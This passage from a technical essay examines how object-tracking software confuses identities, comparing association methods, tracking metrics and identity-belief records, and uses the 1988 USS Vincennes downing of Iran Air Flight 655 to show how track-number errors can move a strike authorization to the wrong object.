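*Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri, 2026) compares the Hungarian method with JPDA for drones that track other drones by laser scanner. In real flights, a quadcopter 45 centimeters across and 10 to 25 meters away typically returned only one or two points per scan, too few to identify it by appearance. Satellite positioning can't reliably show which drone is which when they are within about 2 meters of each other. The researchers therefore compared the tracking methods in a simulator, where the true identities are known, using four scenarios with three detector settings each. The table gives the total number of identity switches across the three settings.

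| Scenario | Hungarian method | JPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Detection gaps of 3 to 5 seconds | 16 | 0 |
| Repeated crossings, less than 3 m apart | 34 | 19 |
| Occasional close approaches | 3 | 0 |
| Always more than 5 m apart | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 19 |

JPDA reduced switches by 64 percent overall, while the average position error grew by only a centimeter. The reduction was only 44 percent in the crossing scenario, the one most like the trucks at the bridge, and all 19 remaining switches happened there. The paper describes its averages of 4.4 and 1.6 switches per run as excluding the scenario with well-separated drones, but the table shows that they include it. Without it, the averages are 5.9 and 2.1, and the percentage stays the same.

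These are small counts from a simulation, and the two methods may have differed in more than the assignment step. The Hungarian method's matching criteria included a penalty for inconsistent velocity and an "identity anchor" from the last confident detection, which the paper doesn't describe for JPDA. Khosravi and colleagues also note that the number of joint pairings grows too fast for JPDA to handle swarms in this form.

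### What it costs to delay the decision

Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps the alternatives separate. At the bridge, the software would store one version of events in which 41 is the truck at 5 meters and another in which it is the truck at 1 meter, and extend both with each new frame. If a clearer view shows a dent that truck A had before the bridge, the correct version becomes more probable and the software can drop the other.

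The number of versions grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous crossings. Ten crossings with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 versions, so the software has to delete most of them. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that keeps at most $3 + 5N^2$ established hypotheses for a cluster with $N$ best-guess tracks, so the limit is 8 for an isolated target and 23 for a confusable pair.

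Another common solution is to look back only a fixed number of scans and treat everything older as final, as *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) describes for satellites. According to *Multi-Scan Implementation of the Trajectory Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter* (2019), this rule assumes any ambiguity has been resolved by then. If truck A's dent comes into view one frame too late, the software has already deleted the correct version.

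A longer window improves precision but takes more computing time, as *Multi-object Tracking via End-to-end Tracklet Searching and Ranking* (2020) notes. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) reports that looking back three scans was close to optimal on one benchmark problem. The time three scans take depends on the sensor. A radar that rotates every ten seconds needs half a minute, while an ordinary video camera captures three frames in a tenth of a second.

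Delay also creates a problem for the operator. The screen has to show number 41 somewhere in the meantime, so it shows the leading version, but a different version may later take the lead. Waiting also helps only if later evidence fits one version better than another. If two clean, identical pickups drive on at the same speed, both versions will continue to fit equally well.

Adari uses a form of delay that needs less computation. The tracker pairs objects immediately, then calculates how much worse the total score would have been if two objects had exchanged numbers. If the difference is below 0.2, it saves both objects' appearance from before the crossing and compares it with later frames. Thirty frames after the last ambiguous moment, it exchanges the two numbers if the evidence clearly favors the exchange. This raised the overall tracking score by one point on each of two benchmarks and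 took less than a millisecond per frame. If the review catches a wrong decision, the error lasts for the ambiguous moment plus 30 frames, or roughly a second of video, rather than for the rest of both tracks.

A weapon can still hit the wrong truck within a second. The correction also moves 41 from truck B to truck A, so if someone looking at truck B issued an authorization during that second, that authorization would move to A too.

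The review begins only after a close decision. In the truck example, the wrong pairing won by a wide margin of 48/9, or about 5.3. Adari's scores are on a different scale, but any test for narrow margins will miss a swap that scores much better than the correct pairing under the motion model.

### When the right detection is missing

Suppose truck A stops under the bridge and B comes out alone at 1 meter. Track 41 now has no correct match, so the software should leave it unmatched. But B is only a third of a standard deviation from the position the filter predicted for A, so B passes the gate and the software assigns it the number 41.

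*Track-Detection Link Prediction for Learned Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) tests separately whether tracking software chooses a wrong detection when the right one is present and whether it accepts a wrong one when the right one is missing. Both tests start with a track that has 50 frames of history. In the rank test, the software receives the object's true next detection along with decoys and must score the true one highest. In the threshold test, it receives only decoys and must score them all below the minimum for a match. Failing the rank test always causes an identity switch, and failing the threshold test causes one whenever the detector misses the object.

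Adžemović ran the tests on two trackers that differed only in their final scoring step and training. One used contrastive learning, a common technique that trains a network to give matching tracks and detections similar numerical summaries. The other learned to predict directly whether a track and a detection belong together. Both did well on the rank test. In the threshold test, the contrastive tracker failed to reject decoys in any configuration, even though some were two box-widths away from the true position. The direct-prediction tracker consistently rejected them.

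Adžemović explains that contrastive training gives nearby rectangles similar summaries. This is enough to pick the best candidate, but not to recognize that all the candidates are wrong. Re-identification software has the same problem when the person it is searching for isn't in the gallery.

The tests were artificial and used only the position, size and detection confidence of the rectangles. The direct-prediction tracker also did better on real videos of dancers and athletes, but it trailed several simpler trackers on a pedestrian benchmark, which Adžemović attributes mainly to limited training data. On dance videos, the assignment step can choose among all pairs with a predicted probability above 1.5 percent, so a match can have a low predicted probability.

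A detection can also go missing because two objects produce only one between them. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026), a simulation of drone tracking by mobile-network signals, found two targets sharing one detection in about 74 percent of intervals. This breaks the rule that each detection comes from at most one object, and it leaves one of the two tracks without a detection.

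Longer gaps cause many of the identity switches in sports video. In the football matches that Adari analyzed, 64 percent of switches followed gaps of more than 20 frames. Nearly all of these happened because the player had left the picture, typically for about 111 frames. Extrapolating the player's motion was useless after such a long absence, and tracking improved when the software reconnected the pieces of each track by appearance alone. This method runs after the event, on a complete recording, and appearance would do little to distinguish two white pickups.

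### Warning signs inside a learned tracker

Some newer trackers use a single neural network for both prediction and matching. The network keeps a numerical summary of each object, called a track query, and updates it from each new image. It uses this summary to find the object in the next frame, so a bad update can affect every later frame.

In *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking*, Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied how these summaries change shortly before an identity switch. They ran an existing tracker on videos of dancers and athletes, and compared the three frames before each switch with more stable periods. In the dance videos, the average change from one frame to the next was 2.884 before a switch and 1.244 in stable periods. In the sports videos, it was 4.645 before a switch and 1.466 in stable periods. A randomly chosen moment before a switch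 shows a larger change than a randomly chosen stable moment about 84 percent of the time for dance and 89 percent for sports.

A large change may just mean that a dancer has spun around, so the researchers also looked at the direction of the change. Before a switch, the updates pointed more strongly toward the summaries of other tracked objects. If the tracker was already following the other object in the coming switch, that object was almost always among the five whose rectangles overlapped most with the first object's. In the truck example, the summary of A would pick up features of B while the two overlap in the image.

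To test whether this mixing contributes to switches, Inoue and colleagues subtracted part of the update that pointed toward overlapping neighbors. Switches fell in eight of nine combinations of tracker and dataset, and rose in the ninth from 1,936 to 1,995. The largest drop was from 3,129 to 2,835, or about 9 percent. Pushing the updates in the opposite direction made tracking worse in all six settings they tried, while corrections of the same size in random directions had no consistent effect. Mixing therefore seems to cause switches, but this correction prevents only a small share of them.

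The study counts a switch whenever an object gets a different number, which includes track breaks, so it doesn't show how well the signal would predict identity transfers. An operator couldn't do much with the warning, because three frames last a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second. False alarms would also be common because switches are rare. As an example with invented figures, if one moment in 1,000 comes just before a switch, and an alarm goes off in 80 percent of those moments and 20 percent of stable ones, it would give about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

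## Measuring identity errors and estimating whether a track is still the authorized object

Inoue and colleagues could tell when each switch happened because annotators had marked every dancer and athlete in the test videos with a true identity. Researchers score trackers by comparing the software's boxes and track numbers with such markings. An operator following truck A doesn't have them and must estimate, during the operation, the chance that track 41 is still truck A. Most of a tracker's test scores are a poor basis for that estimate because they don't separate errors that end an authorization from errors that redirect it.

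### What the scores count

The simplest score is the number of identity switches. As Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, define it, a switch happens when the software correctly detects an object but gives it a different number from the one it had at its last correct detection. Benchmarks often combine this count with detection errors in a score called MOTA, for multi-object tracking accuracy:

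$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{\text{marked boxes}}$$

Here $FN$ is the number of marked objects the software missed, $FP$ is the number of boxes it drew around nothing, and $IDSW$ is the number of identity switches.

A second score, IDF1, looks at the whole video. It pairs each track number with at most one real object, choosing the pairs that agree best overall. A box is right if it has the number paired with its object. *MOTChallenge* (2020), which credits the score to a 2016 paper by Ristani and colleagues, gives the formula

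$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}$$

$IDTP$ counts the tracker's boxes with the right identity number, $IDFP$ counts its other boxes, and $IDFN$ counts the marked boxes that the tracker missed or numbered wrongly.

Luiten and colleagues designed the third score, HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), to give equal weight to finding objects and to keeping their identities. Take one box that shows truck A with the number 41. Let $TPA$ be the number of boxes in the video where A has number 41, $FNA$ the number of marked boxes where A has another number or none, and $FPA$ the number of boxes where 41 is on something other than A. The association score for that box is

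$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{TPA}{TPA + FNA + FPA}$$

HOTA is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and the average of these association scores. The final score is the average of HOTA over 19 thresholds for how closely the boxes must overlap. Leaving $FPA$ out of the association score gives association recall, which falls when an object's history is split among several ID numbers. Leaving out $FNA$ instead gives association precision, which falls when one ID number covers several objects.

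The table applies these definitions to four invented clips of ten frames each. The software detects every truck perfectly, and the only error comes after frame 5.

| After frame 5 | Switches | IDF1 | HOTA | Association recall | Association precision | Authorization for 41 applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, alone on the road, gets number 43 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| A leaves, and B arrives and gets 41 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Truck B |
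| A and B both get new numbers | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| A and B swap numbers | 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Truck B |

The switch count penalizes the first clip, where the authorization only lapses, but not the second, where it moves to the wrong truck. MOTA also favors the second clip, scoring it 1.0 and the first 0.9. Luiten and colleagues show the same problem with a two-frame video, in which a break scores 0.5 and a transfer scores 1.0. They warn that developers could raise their MOTA by merging the tracks of different objects.

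The count does include a transfer if the object that receives the number had a different one before. In the last clip, B's number changes from 42 to 41, which adds one switch, and A adds another. But two breaks also add two switches, so the total doesn't show which kind of error occurred. The count omits transfers to objects that had no number before, such as a truck that was parked under the bridge and drives out as A stops there.

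IDF1 is the same for all four clips. HOTA is lower for the swap than for the two breaks, but it is the same for a single break and a transfer to a newcomer. Only association precision separates the clips in which the authorization passes to another object from those in which it doesn't.

Luiten and colleagues recommend different parts of HOTA for different uses. For surveillance, they emphasize finding every object, since human observers can ignore extra detections. That suits a guard watching a perimeter better than an operator following one authorized truck. Their weighted version of HOTA could be adapted to that operator's needs. With the weight on $FNA$ set to zero, the two clips with breaks would score 1.00 and the two with transfers 0.71.

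Even association precision can be high just before a strike on the wrong object. Suppose track number 41 is assigned to truck A for 990 frames. Truck A then turns off behind a building, and the number is assigned to newly arrived truck B for the last 10 frames, until the missile hits. The switch count is 0, IDF1 and HOTA are both 0.99, and association precision is 0.98. These scores average over the whole video, but whether the strike hits the right truck depends on which one has the number at impact.

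### Results from drone video

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced DynUAV, a benchmark of 42 drone videos with over 1.7 million marked boxes, in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*. They say earlier drone benchmarks mostly used smooth, predictable flights. For DynUAV, they flew a small commercial drone at 80 to 120 meters and made it circle, zoom and change speed. They tested 11 trackers with the same detector on seven of the videos. The trackers made between 256 and 6,452 identity switches. IDF1 ranged from 58 to 75 percent and HOTA from 51 to 63 percent. The table shows four of the trackers.

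| Tracker | MOTA | Switches | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongSORT | 68.2 | 1,394 | 71.2 | 60.9 |
| TrackTrack | 67.0 | 256 | 74.8 | 62.7 |
| OC-SORT | 60.7 | 1,660 | 58.1 | 51.7 |
| U2MOT | 55.2 | 6,452 | 58.9 | 51.5 |

A buyer choosing by MOTA would pick StrongSORT, which made more than five times as many switches as TrackTrack. The published figures imply that the test videos contain about 263,000 marked boxes, so removing all of TrackTrack's switches would raise its MOTA by only 0.1 percentage points. Luiten and colleagues found a similar imbalance on a pedestrian benchmark, where the ten leading trackers averaged nearly 100 detection errors per switch.

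IDF1 and the switch count can also rank trackers differently. U2MOT made almost four times as many switches as OC-SORT but had a slightly higher IDF1, because IDF1 depends on how much of the video the errors affect. The results also appear to list how many track numbers each tracker issued, 8,881 for U2MOT and 1,125 for TrackTrack. If so, most of U2MOT's switches were probably breaks, since a break uses a new number and a transfer doesn't.

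A video of an overpass was among the hardest, which fits the example of the two trucks. Ye and colleagues attribute switches mainly to long periods out of sight and drastic changes of viewpoint. They also tested a correction that estimates how the drone's movement has shifted the picture and adjusts the predicted positions to match. The correction cut switches from 439 to 256 for TrackTrack and from 1,123 to 583 for another tracker, AdapTrack, but only from 6,731 to 6,452 for U2MOT. For some trackers, a large share of the switches therefore comes from the drone's movement, and a rate measured from a hovering drone could be far too low for one that is maneuvering.

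The markings themselves are less reliable at the overpass, because the annotators kept marking a hidden object's position as long as they could infer it from the object's path. If two identical trucks changed places out of sight, an annotator could make the same mistake as the tracker, and the tracker's error would then be scored as correct.

The results from Chou and colleagues are another example of scores that disagree. On the 20 drone sequences they used, ByteTrack made the fewest switches of the six trackers, 139, while DeepSORT made 416. In the two separate bridge videos, however, ByteTrack lost the original ID numbers of four of the six vehicles and DeepSORT lost only one. Six vehicles are too few to rank the trackers, but they show that a tracker with few switches overall can still perform poorly at the spot that matters.

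The same researchers tested which cues prevent switches. Their tracker made 224 switches using appearance alone, 194 using motion alone and 179 using box overlap alone. The best combination of all three made 172, but they chose it using the test videos, so this result may be slightly optimistic. The ranking makes sense for small vehicles seen from above, where a box may contain only a few dozen pixels. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that they give only examples of tracking through occlusion and don't evaluate it quantitatively.

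### How long a switch lasts

A switch that lasts a tenth of a second is less likely to coincide with a missile's arrival than one that lasts a minute. In *FC-Track*, Ju, Zhao and Namiki (2026) measured how many consecutive frames a tracker stayed on the wrong identity before it recovered or dropped the track. Their tracker, also called FC-Track, adds a correction step to TrackTrack. When one person's box largely covers another's, the tracker keeps the appearance features from before the overlap. It then compares new detections with both people and reassigns a detection if it clearly fits the other person better.

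The table gives results on a benchmark of pedestrian videos called MOT17. The last two columns follow from the published counts, averages and percentages.

| Tracker | Switches | Mean length (frames) | Median length | Switches over 10 frames | Total frames on a wrong identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 201 | 33.0 | 11 | 101 | 6,641 |
| BoT-SORT | 199 | 32.9 | 5 | 77 | 6,545 |
| TrackTrack | 236 | 22.9 | 5 | 87 | 5,400 |
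| FC-Track | 308 | 18.3 | 3 | 91 | 5,646 |

Ju and colleagues emphasize that only 30 percent of FC-Track's switches last more than 10 frames, compared with 37 percent for TrackTrack. The percentage is lower because FC-Track made many more short switches. It also made slightly more long ones, 91 compared with 87, and spent slightly more total time on wrong identities. But boxes with the right identity under IDF1's definition rose from 42,144 to 42,305, or 0.4 percent. The correction therefore seems to have changed the pattern of errors more than the overall amount.

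The distribution of switch lengths is more useful here than the comparison between trackers. Half of FC-Track's switches last three frames or fewer, a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second, but the mean is 18 frames because a minority last much longer. An operator who looks at the screen once a second would miss most of the short switches, and the long ones would look like normal tracking. A short switch doesn't always mean the tracker returned to the original object, because the measurement also stops when the tracker drops the track.

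### Why no score gives the chance of hitting the wrong truck

TrackTrack's 5,400 frames on wrong identities come from a test with about 54,000 boxes, or one box in ten. That rate can't be used as the chance that a missile hits the wrong target, because it comes from pedestrians in crowds filmed mostly from near street level, while the two trucks are on a road seen from above. It is also an average over everyone in the picture, most of whom nobody would target. The risk for truck A depends on how often it has passed similar trucks since the authorization, and how similar they were.

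The benchmarks also don't measure mistakes made before tracking starts. In Kabul, the drones followed one white Corolla for eight hours, apparently without losing it. A tracker that did the same on a benchmark would make no switches and score 100 percent on IDF1, because benchmarks don't test whether the car fits the intelligence. They also don't test what happens after tracking, when an operator may notice an error or a weapon's own lock may introduce another.

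To estimate the risk, researchers would have to count transfers separately from breaks, then divide the number of transfers by the number of ambiguous crossings. They would need many crossings, because even if 30 independent crossings produced no transfers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 percent per crossing. Researchers have also shown that transfers can be induced deliberately, so a rate measured in ordinary traffic may underestimate the risk when a target is trying to escape.

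### How confidence in identity declines

Suppose such a rate were available. Trucks A and B look alike and pass each other several times, and at each ambiguous crossing there is a chance $e$ that the software swaps their numbers. Let $p_n$ be the chance that 41 is on truck A after $n$ crossings. The number can be right after the next crossing in two ways: it was right and no swap happened, or it was wrong and a swap put it back. So

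$$p_{n+1} = p_n(1-e) + (1-p_n)\,e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that each crossing multiplies the distance from one half by $1-2e$. Starting from certainty, this gives

$$p_n = \frac{1 + (1-2e)^n}{2}$$

If each crossing has a 10 percent chance of a swap, the identity confidence after three crossings is $(1 + 0.8^3)/2 = 0.756$. This is the 0.729 chance of no swap plus the 0.027 chance of two swaps, which cancel out. After ten crossings the confidence is 0.554, barely better than chance. If the trucks are so alike that the chance of a swap is one half, a single crossing lowers the confidence to 0.5.

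A later observation can restore confidence if it distinguishes the two trucks. Suppose the camera now shows what looks like truck A's dent on truck 41's tailgate, and that this view is nine times as likely if the truck is A as if it is B. The odds after three crossings are 0.756 to 0.244, or about 3.1 to 1. Multiplying by nine gives about 28 to 1, a probability of 0.965. After ten crossings, the same view would give 0.918, only slightly more than the 0.9 it would give an operator who had no idea which truck was which, so almost all of that confidence comes from the dent rather than the tracking.

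The formula assumes that the chance of a swap is known and constant, and that swaps at different crossings are independent. The first assumption can fail badly. In the bridge example, the software estimated a 6.5 percent chance that its pairing was wrong, but it used a motion model that didn't fit what the drivers did, and the pairing was wrong. If that model fits these drivers badly, it may also fail at their next crossing, so the errors may not be independent.

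With more lookalikes, confidence can fall further. If five identical pickups keep mixing until nobody can tell them apart, each has a one in five chance of being truck A. These figures describe only whether the track is still on the object the operator approved, not whether that object was the right one.

### Precise position, uncertain identity

A truck's estimated position can remain accurate while its identity becomes uncertain. Each new detection corrects the estimated position, whichever truck it comes from. If the two trucks look the same, the detection doesn't show which one had the mortar. After ten crossings with a 10 percent chance of a swap at each, the software might locate both trucks to within a meter and still have only a 55 percent chance of having the track numbers on the correct trucks.

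Engineers call it mixed labelling when the objects' positions are clear but it is uncertain which label belongs to which object. If two trucks could be labelled either way with equal probability, averaging the two possibilities, as JPDA can do, places both labels between the trucks. Choosing one possibility gives a sharp, believable picture that has an even chance of being wrong. A more accurate display would show the two positions and, separately, the probability that each truck is the authorized one.

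### Keeping a record of who might be who

Guibas's *The Identity Management Problem* defines identity management as maintaining the probabilities of which track belongs to which identity. These probabilities change when a sensor observes something that bears on identity, or when targets come so close together that their identities mix.

An identity-belief matrix stores these probabilities in a table with a row for each track and a column for each object. Suppose tracks 41, 42 and 43 start out on trucks A, B and C with certainty. Tracks 41 and 42 then cross with a 10 percent chance of a swap, and later 42 and 43 cross with a 50 percent chance. The result is this:

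| Track | Truck A | Truck B | Truck C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 43 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Each crossing replaces each of the two tracks' rows with a weighted average of both and leaves the other rows unchanged. Every row and column still adds up to 1, because each track follows one truck and each truck has one track. Track 43 now has a 5 percent chance of being truck A, even though it never came near track 41. Software that compared only tracks that had met directly would miss this possibility.

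The matrix is compact, but it leaves out how the identities depend on one another. Suppose every entry in a table for three trucks is one third. All six ways of assigning the trucks to the tracks could be equally likely, or only three could be possible: the original order (A, B, C) and its two rotations, (B, C, A) and (C, A, B). If a camera then confirms that track 41 is truck A, track 42 is equally likely to be B or C in the first case, but is certainly B in the second.

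To keep that information, the software would have to store a probability for every permutation, meaning every complete assignment of identities to tracks. Guibas points out that the number of permutations grows factorially with the number of targets. Three tracks have 6 permutations and ten have 3,628,800, whereas a matrix for ten tracks has only 100 entries. Shin, Lee and colleagues note in *Lazy Inference on Object Identities in Wireless Sensor Networks* that an explicit distribution over all assignments may require exponential storage and computation. To avoid these exponential requirements, Shin, Guibas and Zhao developed a representation called Identity-Mass Flow in *A Distributed Algorithm for Managing Multi-Target Identities in Wireless Ad-hoc Sensor Networks*. It uses local information, such as what happens when two targets meet, to update the identities of all the targets.

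Truck A was chosen for attack because somebody saw a mortar being loaded, so what matters most is which track that observation belongs to now. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Overcomplete Radon Bases for Target Property Management in Sensor Networks*, treat such facts separately from names and note that when tracked objects mix, it becomes ambiguous which object has a given property. In the matrix above, "carried a mortar" should follow truck A's column, with a probability of 90 percent on track 41 and 5 percent on each of the others. A system that stores the mortar as a note on track 41 keeps it there with a probability of 100 percent.

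### Attaching evidence to tracks that have crossed

Farrell (2022), an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does military research, presents a procedure for this problem in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*. The paper considers a hostile track and a civilian track that cross. According to Farrell, engineers have usually either marked both tracks as unknown, which loses everything the operator had learned earlier, or left both identifications as they were, which gives each a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

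Farrell instead gives both tracks the same combined identification, which records that one of the two earlier findings applies but not which. Farrell's example has two types, called hostile and civilian here. Before the crossing, the evidence for the first track gives 0.9 to hostile and 0.1 to civilian, and the evidence for the second is the reverse. Because the combined identification must hold whichever finding applies to a track, it gives weight to a single type only when both findings point to that type. That weight is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for hostile and the same for civilian. The remaining 0.82 goes to "hostile or civilian" and is not divided between them.

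Suppose new evidence then clearly belongs to the second track and gives 0.9 to civilian and 0.1 to hostile. Combining it with the shared record gives 0.819 for civilian and 0.091 for hostile. The remaining 0.09 is conflict between the old and new evidence. If the conflict is left out and the other two values are rescaled to sum to 1, the track is again 90 percent likely to be civilian.

Many methods would discard the conflict automatically, but Farrell keeps it as a sign that the true answer may not be on the list. Farrell illustrates the danger of discarding it with a patient who sees two doctors. One thinks a migraine is 99 percent likely and a stroke 1 percent, and the other thinks allergies are 99 percent likely and a stroke 1 percent. Under standard ways of combining the two opinions, the patient is certainly having a stroke, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.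 Farrell's method gives a stroke 0.01 percent and assigns the remaining 99.99 percent to something neither doctor considered.

The procedure also handles evidence that arrives late. In Farrell's example, a sensor takes a picture of an object at minute 70, but the picture doesn't reach the system until minute 150, after two tracks became too close to tell apart at minute 140. The software stores each track's history in segments and notes where tracks became ambiguous. It looks up which tracks were separate at minute 70 and attaches the picture to one of them only if the location fits that track and no other. It then carries the evidence forward to minute 140 and gives both tracks the combined identification. A simpler system might ignore the ambiguity and attach the picture to whichever object has the matching number at minute 150.

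This scheme treats two tracks as ambiguous if their positions and velocities are close relative to the uncertainty. It can catch cases that a test of the assignment's winning margin would miss. At the bridge, the software predicted the trucks at 0 and 6 meters, each with a standard deviation of 3 meters, so the squared distance between the predictions is $36/18 = 2$. Farrell's example uses a 10 percent error rate to set the threshold for position and velocity in three dimensions. The corresponding threshold for position along one road would be about 2.7, so the software would flag the trucks as ambiguous, even though the wrong pairing won by a wide margin. The flag still depends on the motion model. If the model gave a standard deviation of 2 meters, the squared distance would be 4.5, and the software would treat the trucks as separate.

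Farrell's evidence concerns a track's type, so it can distinguish two objects only if they differ in type. After a tank and a bus cross, a new picture can show which track is the tank. If two white pickups cross, the picture would have to show something that only one of them has, such as a dent or a mortar.

Farrell also describes a deduction that software could make to speed up targeting. If a hostile and a civilian track cross, and later evidence shows that one of them is civilian, the other must be hostile. The deduction holds only if the same two vehicles enter and leave the crossing. Suppose the hostile truck stops under the bridge and a civilian truck that was parked there drives out in its place. If evidence then correctly identifies one of the two trucks on the road as civilian, the software would mark the other as hostile, although nobody has observed anything suspicious about it.

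## Passing tracks between sensors, ships and operators

A single system can confuse two trucks when their paths cross, and most military operations involve several systems that exchange tracks. Each system first creates and numbers its own tracks. Software then compares them, matches those that appear to describe the same object, and keeps one shared number for that object. Engineers call this step track correlation. A mistake in correlation can move an authorization to another object even if every sensor has tracked perfectly.

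### How two tracks become one

Suppose a second drone arrives over the road with the two white pickups. The first drone has truck A as track 41, at 0 meters along the road, and truck B as track 42, 30 meters ahead. To decide whether a track from one drone and a track from the other describe the same truck, the software can use a version of the normalized distance from data association:

$$d^2 = \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

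Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two estimated positions, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 7 meters and the threshold is again 6.63, two tracks less than about 25 meters apart can be from the same truck.

Now suppose the second drone's camera points slightly off its recorded angle, so the drone places everything 28 meters too far back. It reports A at −28 meters and B at 2 meters. A is too far from track 41 to match ($d^2 = 8$), but B matches it almost exactly ($d^2 = 0.04$). The software gives B the number 41 and treats A as a new vehicle. Neither drone has lost or confused a truck, yet an operator who strikes 41 using the second drone's picture will hit B.

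More observations won't correct this, because the formula assumes that errors vary randomly around zero, and the second drone makes the same 28-meter error every time. Comparing the whole pattern of positions works better, because both trucks fit if the software moves all the second drone's positions forward by 28 meters. This method doesn't work with only one truck in view, since a single position doesn't form a pattern.

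A stricter threshold for matching tracks makes it more likely that one truck will appear twice, for example as tracks 41 and 71. An operator may have permission to strike 41 while an analyst attaches a warning about children on board to 71. The strike would then hit the authorized truck, and nobody would have connected the warning to it. A looser threshold makes it more likely that the software will merge two trucks into one track. One truck then disappears from the shared picture, and when the trucks separate, the track number may end up on either one.

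Reusing track numbers causes another problem. When the software discovers that tracks 41 and 71 are the same truck, it keeps one number and may later assign the other to a different object. Anyone who still uses the old number for the truck will then be referring to that other object.

Identity signals must also be matched to tracks. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or ground station sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. A person or computer must then use the reply's direction and delay to decide which track it belongs to. Matching a reply to the wrong track gives one aircraft another's identity. A friendly aircraft stays unidentified if its reply isn't matched to any track.

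### One airliner, two numbers

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner, an Airbus A300, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

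The Vincennes's radar detected the airliner at 10:17 a.m. Iranian time, 47 nautical miles away, and the ship reported it to other ships as track 4474. By 10:19 the airliner's track number was 4131. Dotterway (1992) explains the change in a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, drawing on interviews with the ship's captain, Will Rogers.

Ships shared tracks over a data link called Link 11, and each had its own block of track numbers so that no two ships would use the same one. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and gave the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, detected the airliner at almost the same moment and reported it as 4130, a number outside its own block. The Sides then dropped off the link, came back and reported the airliner as 4131, also outside its block. The Aegis computer correctly matched 4474 and 4131 as the same aircraft,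 kept 4131 and returned 4474 to the pool of unused numbers.

The computer did this automatically, without alerting the operators. The feature was useful because Aegis could follow several hundred contacts, but the ship's block held fewer than 200 numbers. Aegis also gave each contact an internal number that operators couldn't see. Flight 655 kept the same internal number from first detection until the missile hit.

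### A reply from the runway

At 10:20, the ship's identification supervisor saw an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and announced a possible F-14 fighter. The reply's code was 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 was sending only a civilian reply, Mode III with the code 6760, and the Aegis computer had attached that reply to the correct track.

The supervisor had used a separate console that displayed replies from one chosen patch of sky, called a range gate. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on the screen moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed over the airport until somebody moved it by hand. The console could therefore display a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there while the airliner was selected. Atmospheric layers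 that day were bending radio signals along the surface, which could have carried the reply to the ship.

Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had wrongly matched the reply to track 4131, but didn't establish which aircraft had sent it. It could have been an F-14, an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the Navy's historical account, gives an F-14 on the ground as the most likely source.

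The F-14 label spread quickly. An operator tagged 4131 as an F-14 on the large display, and at 10:21 the Vincennes told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that it intended to engage an inbound F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time data link, so he couldn't check the identification. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

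The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, reached a different conclusion about the same track. He saw a steady climb and no radar signals of the kind an F-14 would send, and judged it to be an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson assumed the Vincennes had better information and didn't pass on his judgment. The link had carried the Sides's track number for the airliner to the Vincennes, but not Carlson's opinion of what it was.

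### "What is 4474 doing?"

Meanwhile, track number 4474 had come back into use. According to Dotterway, the destroyer USS Spruance had given the number to an A-6, an American attack jet flying over the Gulf of Oman. The British ship HMS Manchester then joined the Vincennes's link and brought the Spruance's track with it. Cox writes instead that the computer reassigned the number. In both accounts, 4474 now referred to an American jet that was descending.

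When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. He recalled that somebody typed the four digits into a console instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, which brought up the American jet. The answer was that 4474 was descending at high speed, which Cox notes was true of the jet, not the airliner.

The data tapes confirm that one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds between 10:22 and 10:23. The table compares that reading with the airliner's data from the same minute, when the airliner was 20 miles away.

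| | 4131 (Flight 655) | 4474 (American jet) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Vincennes | 20 nautical miles | 110 nautical miles |
| Direction from the Vincennes | North-northeast | Southeast |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet | 11,900 feet |
| Speed | 360 knots | 448 knots |

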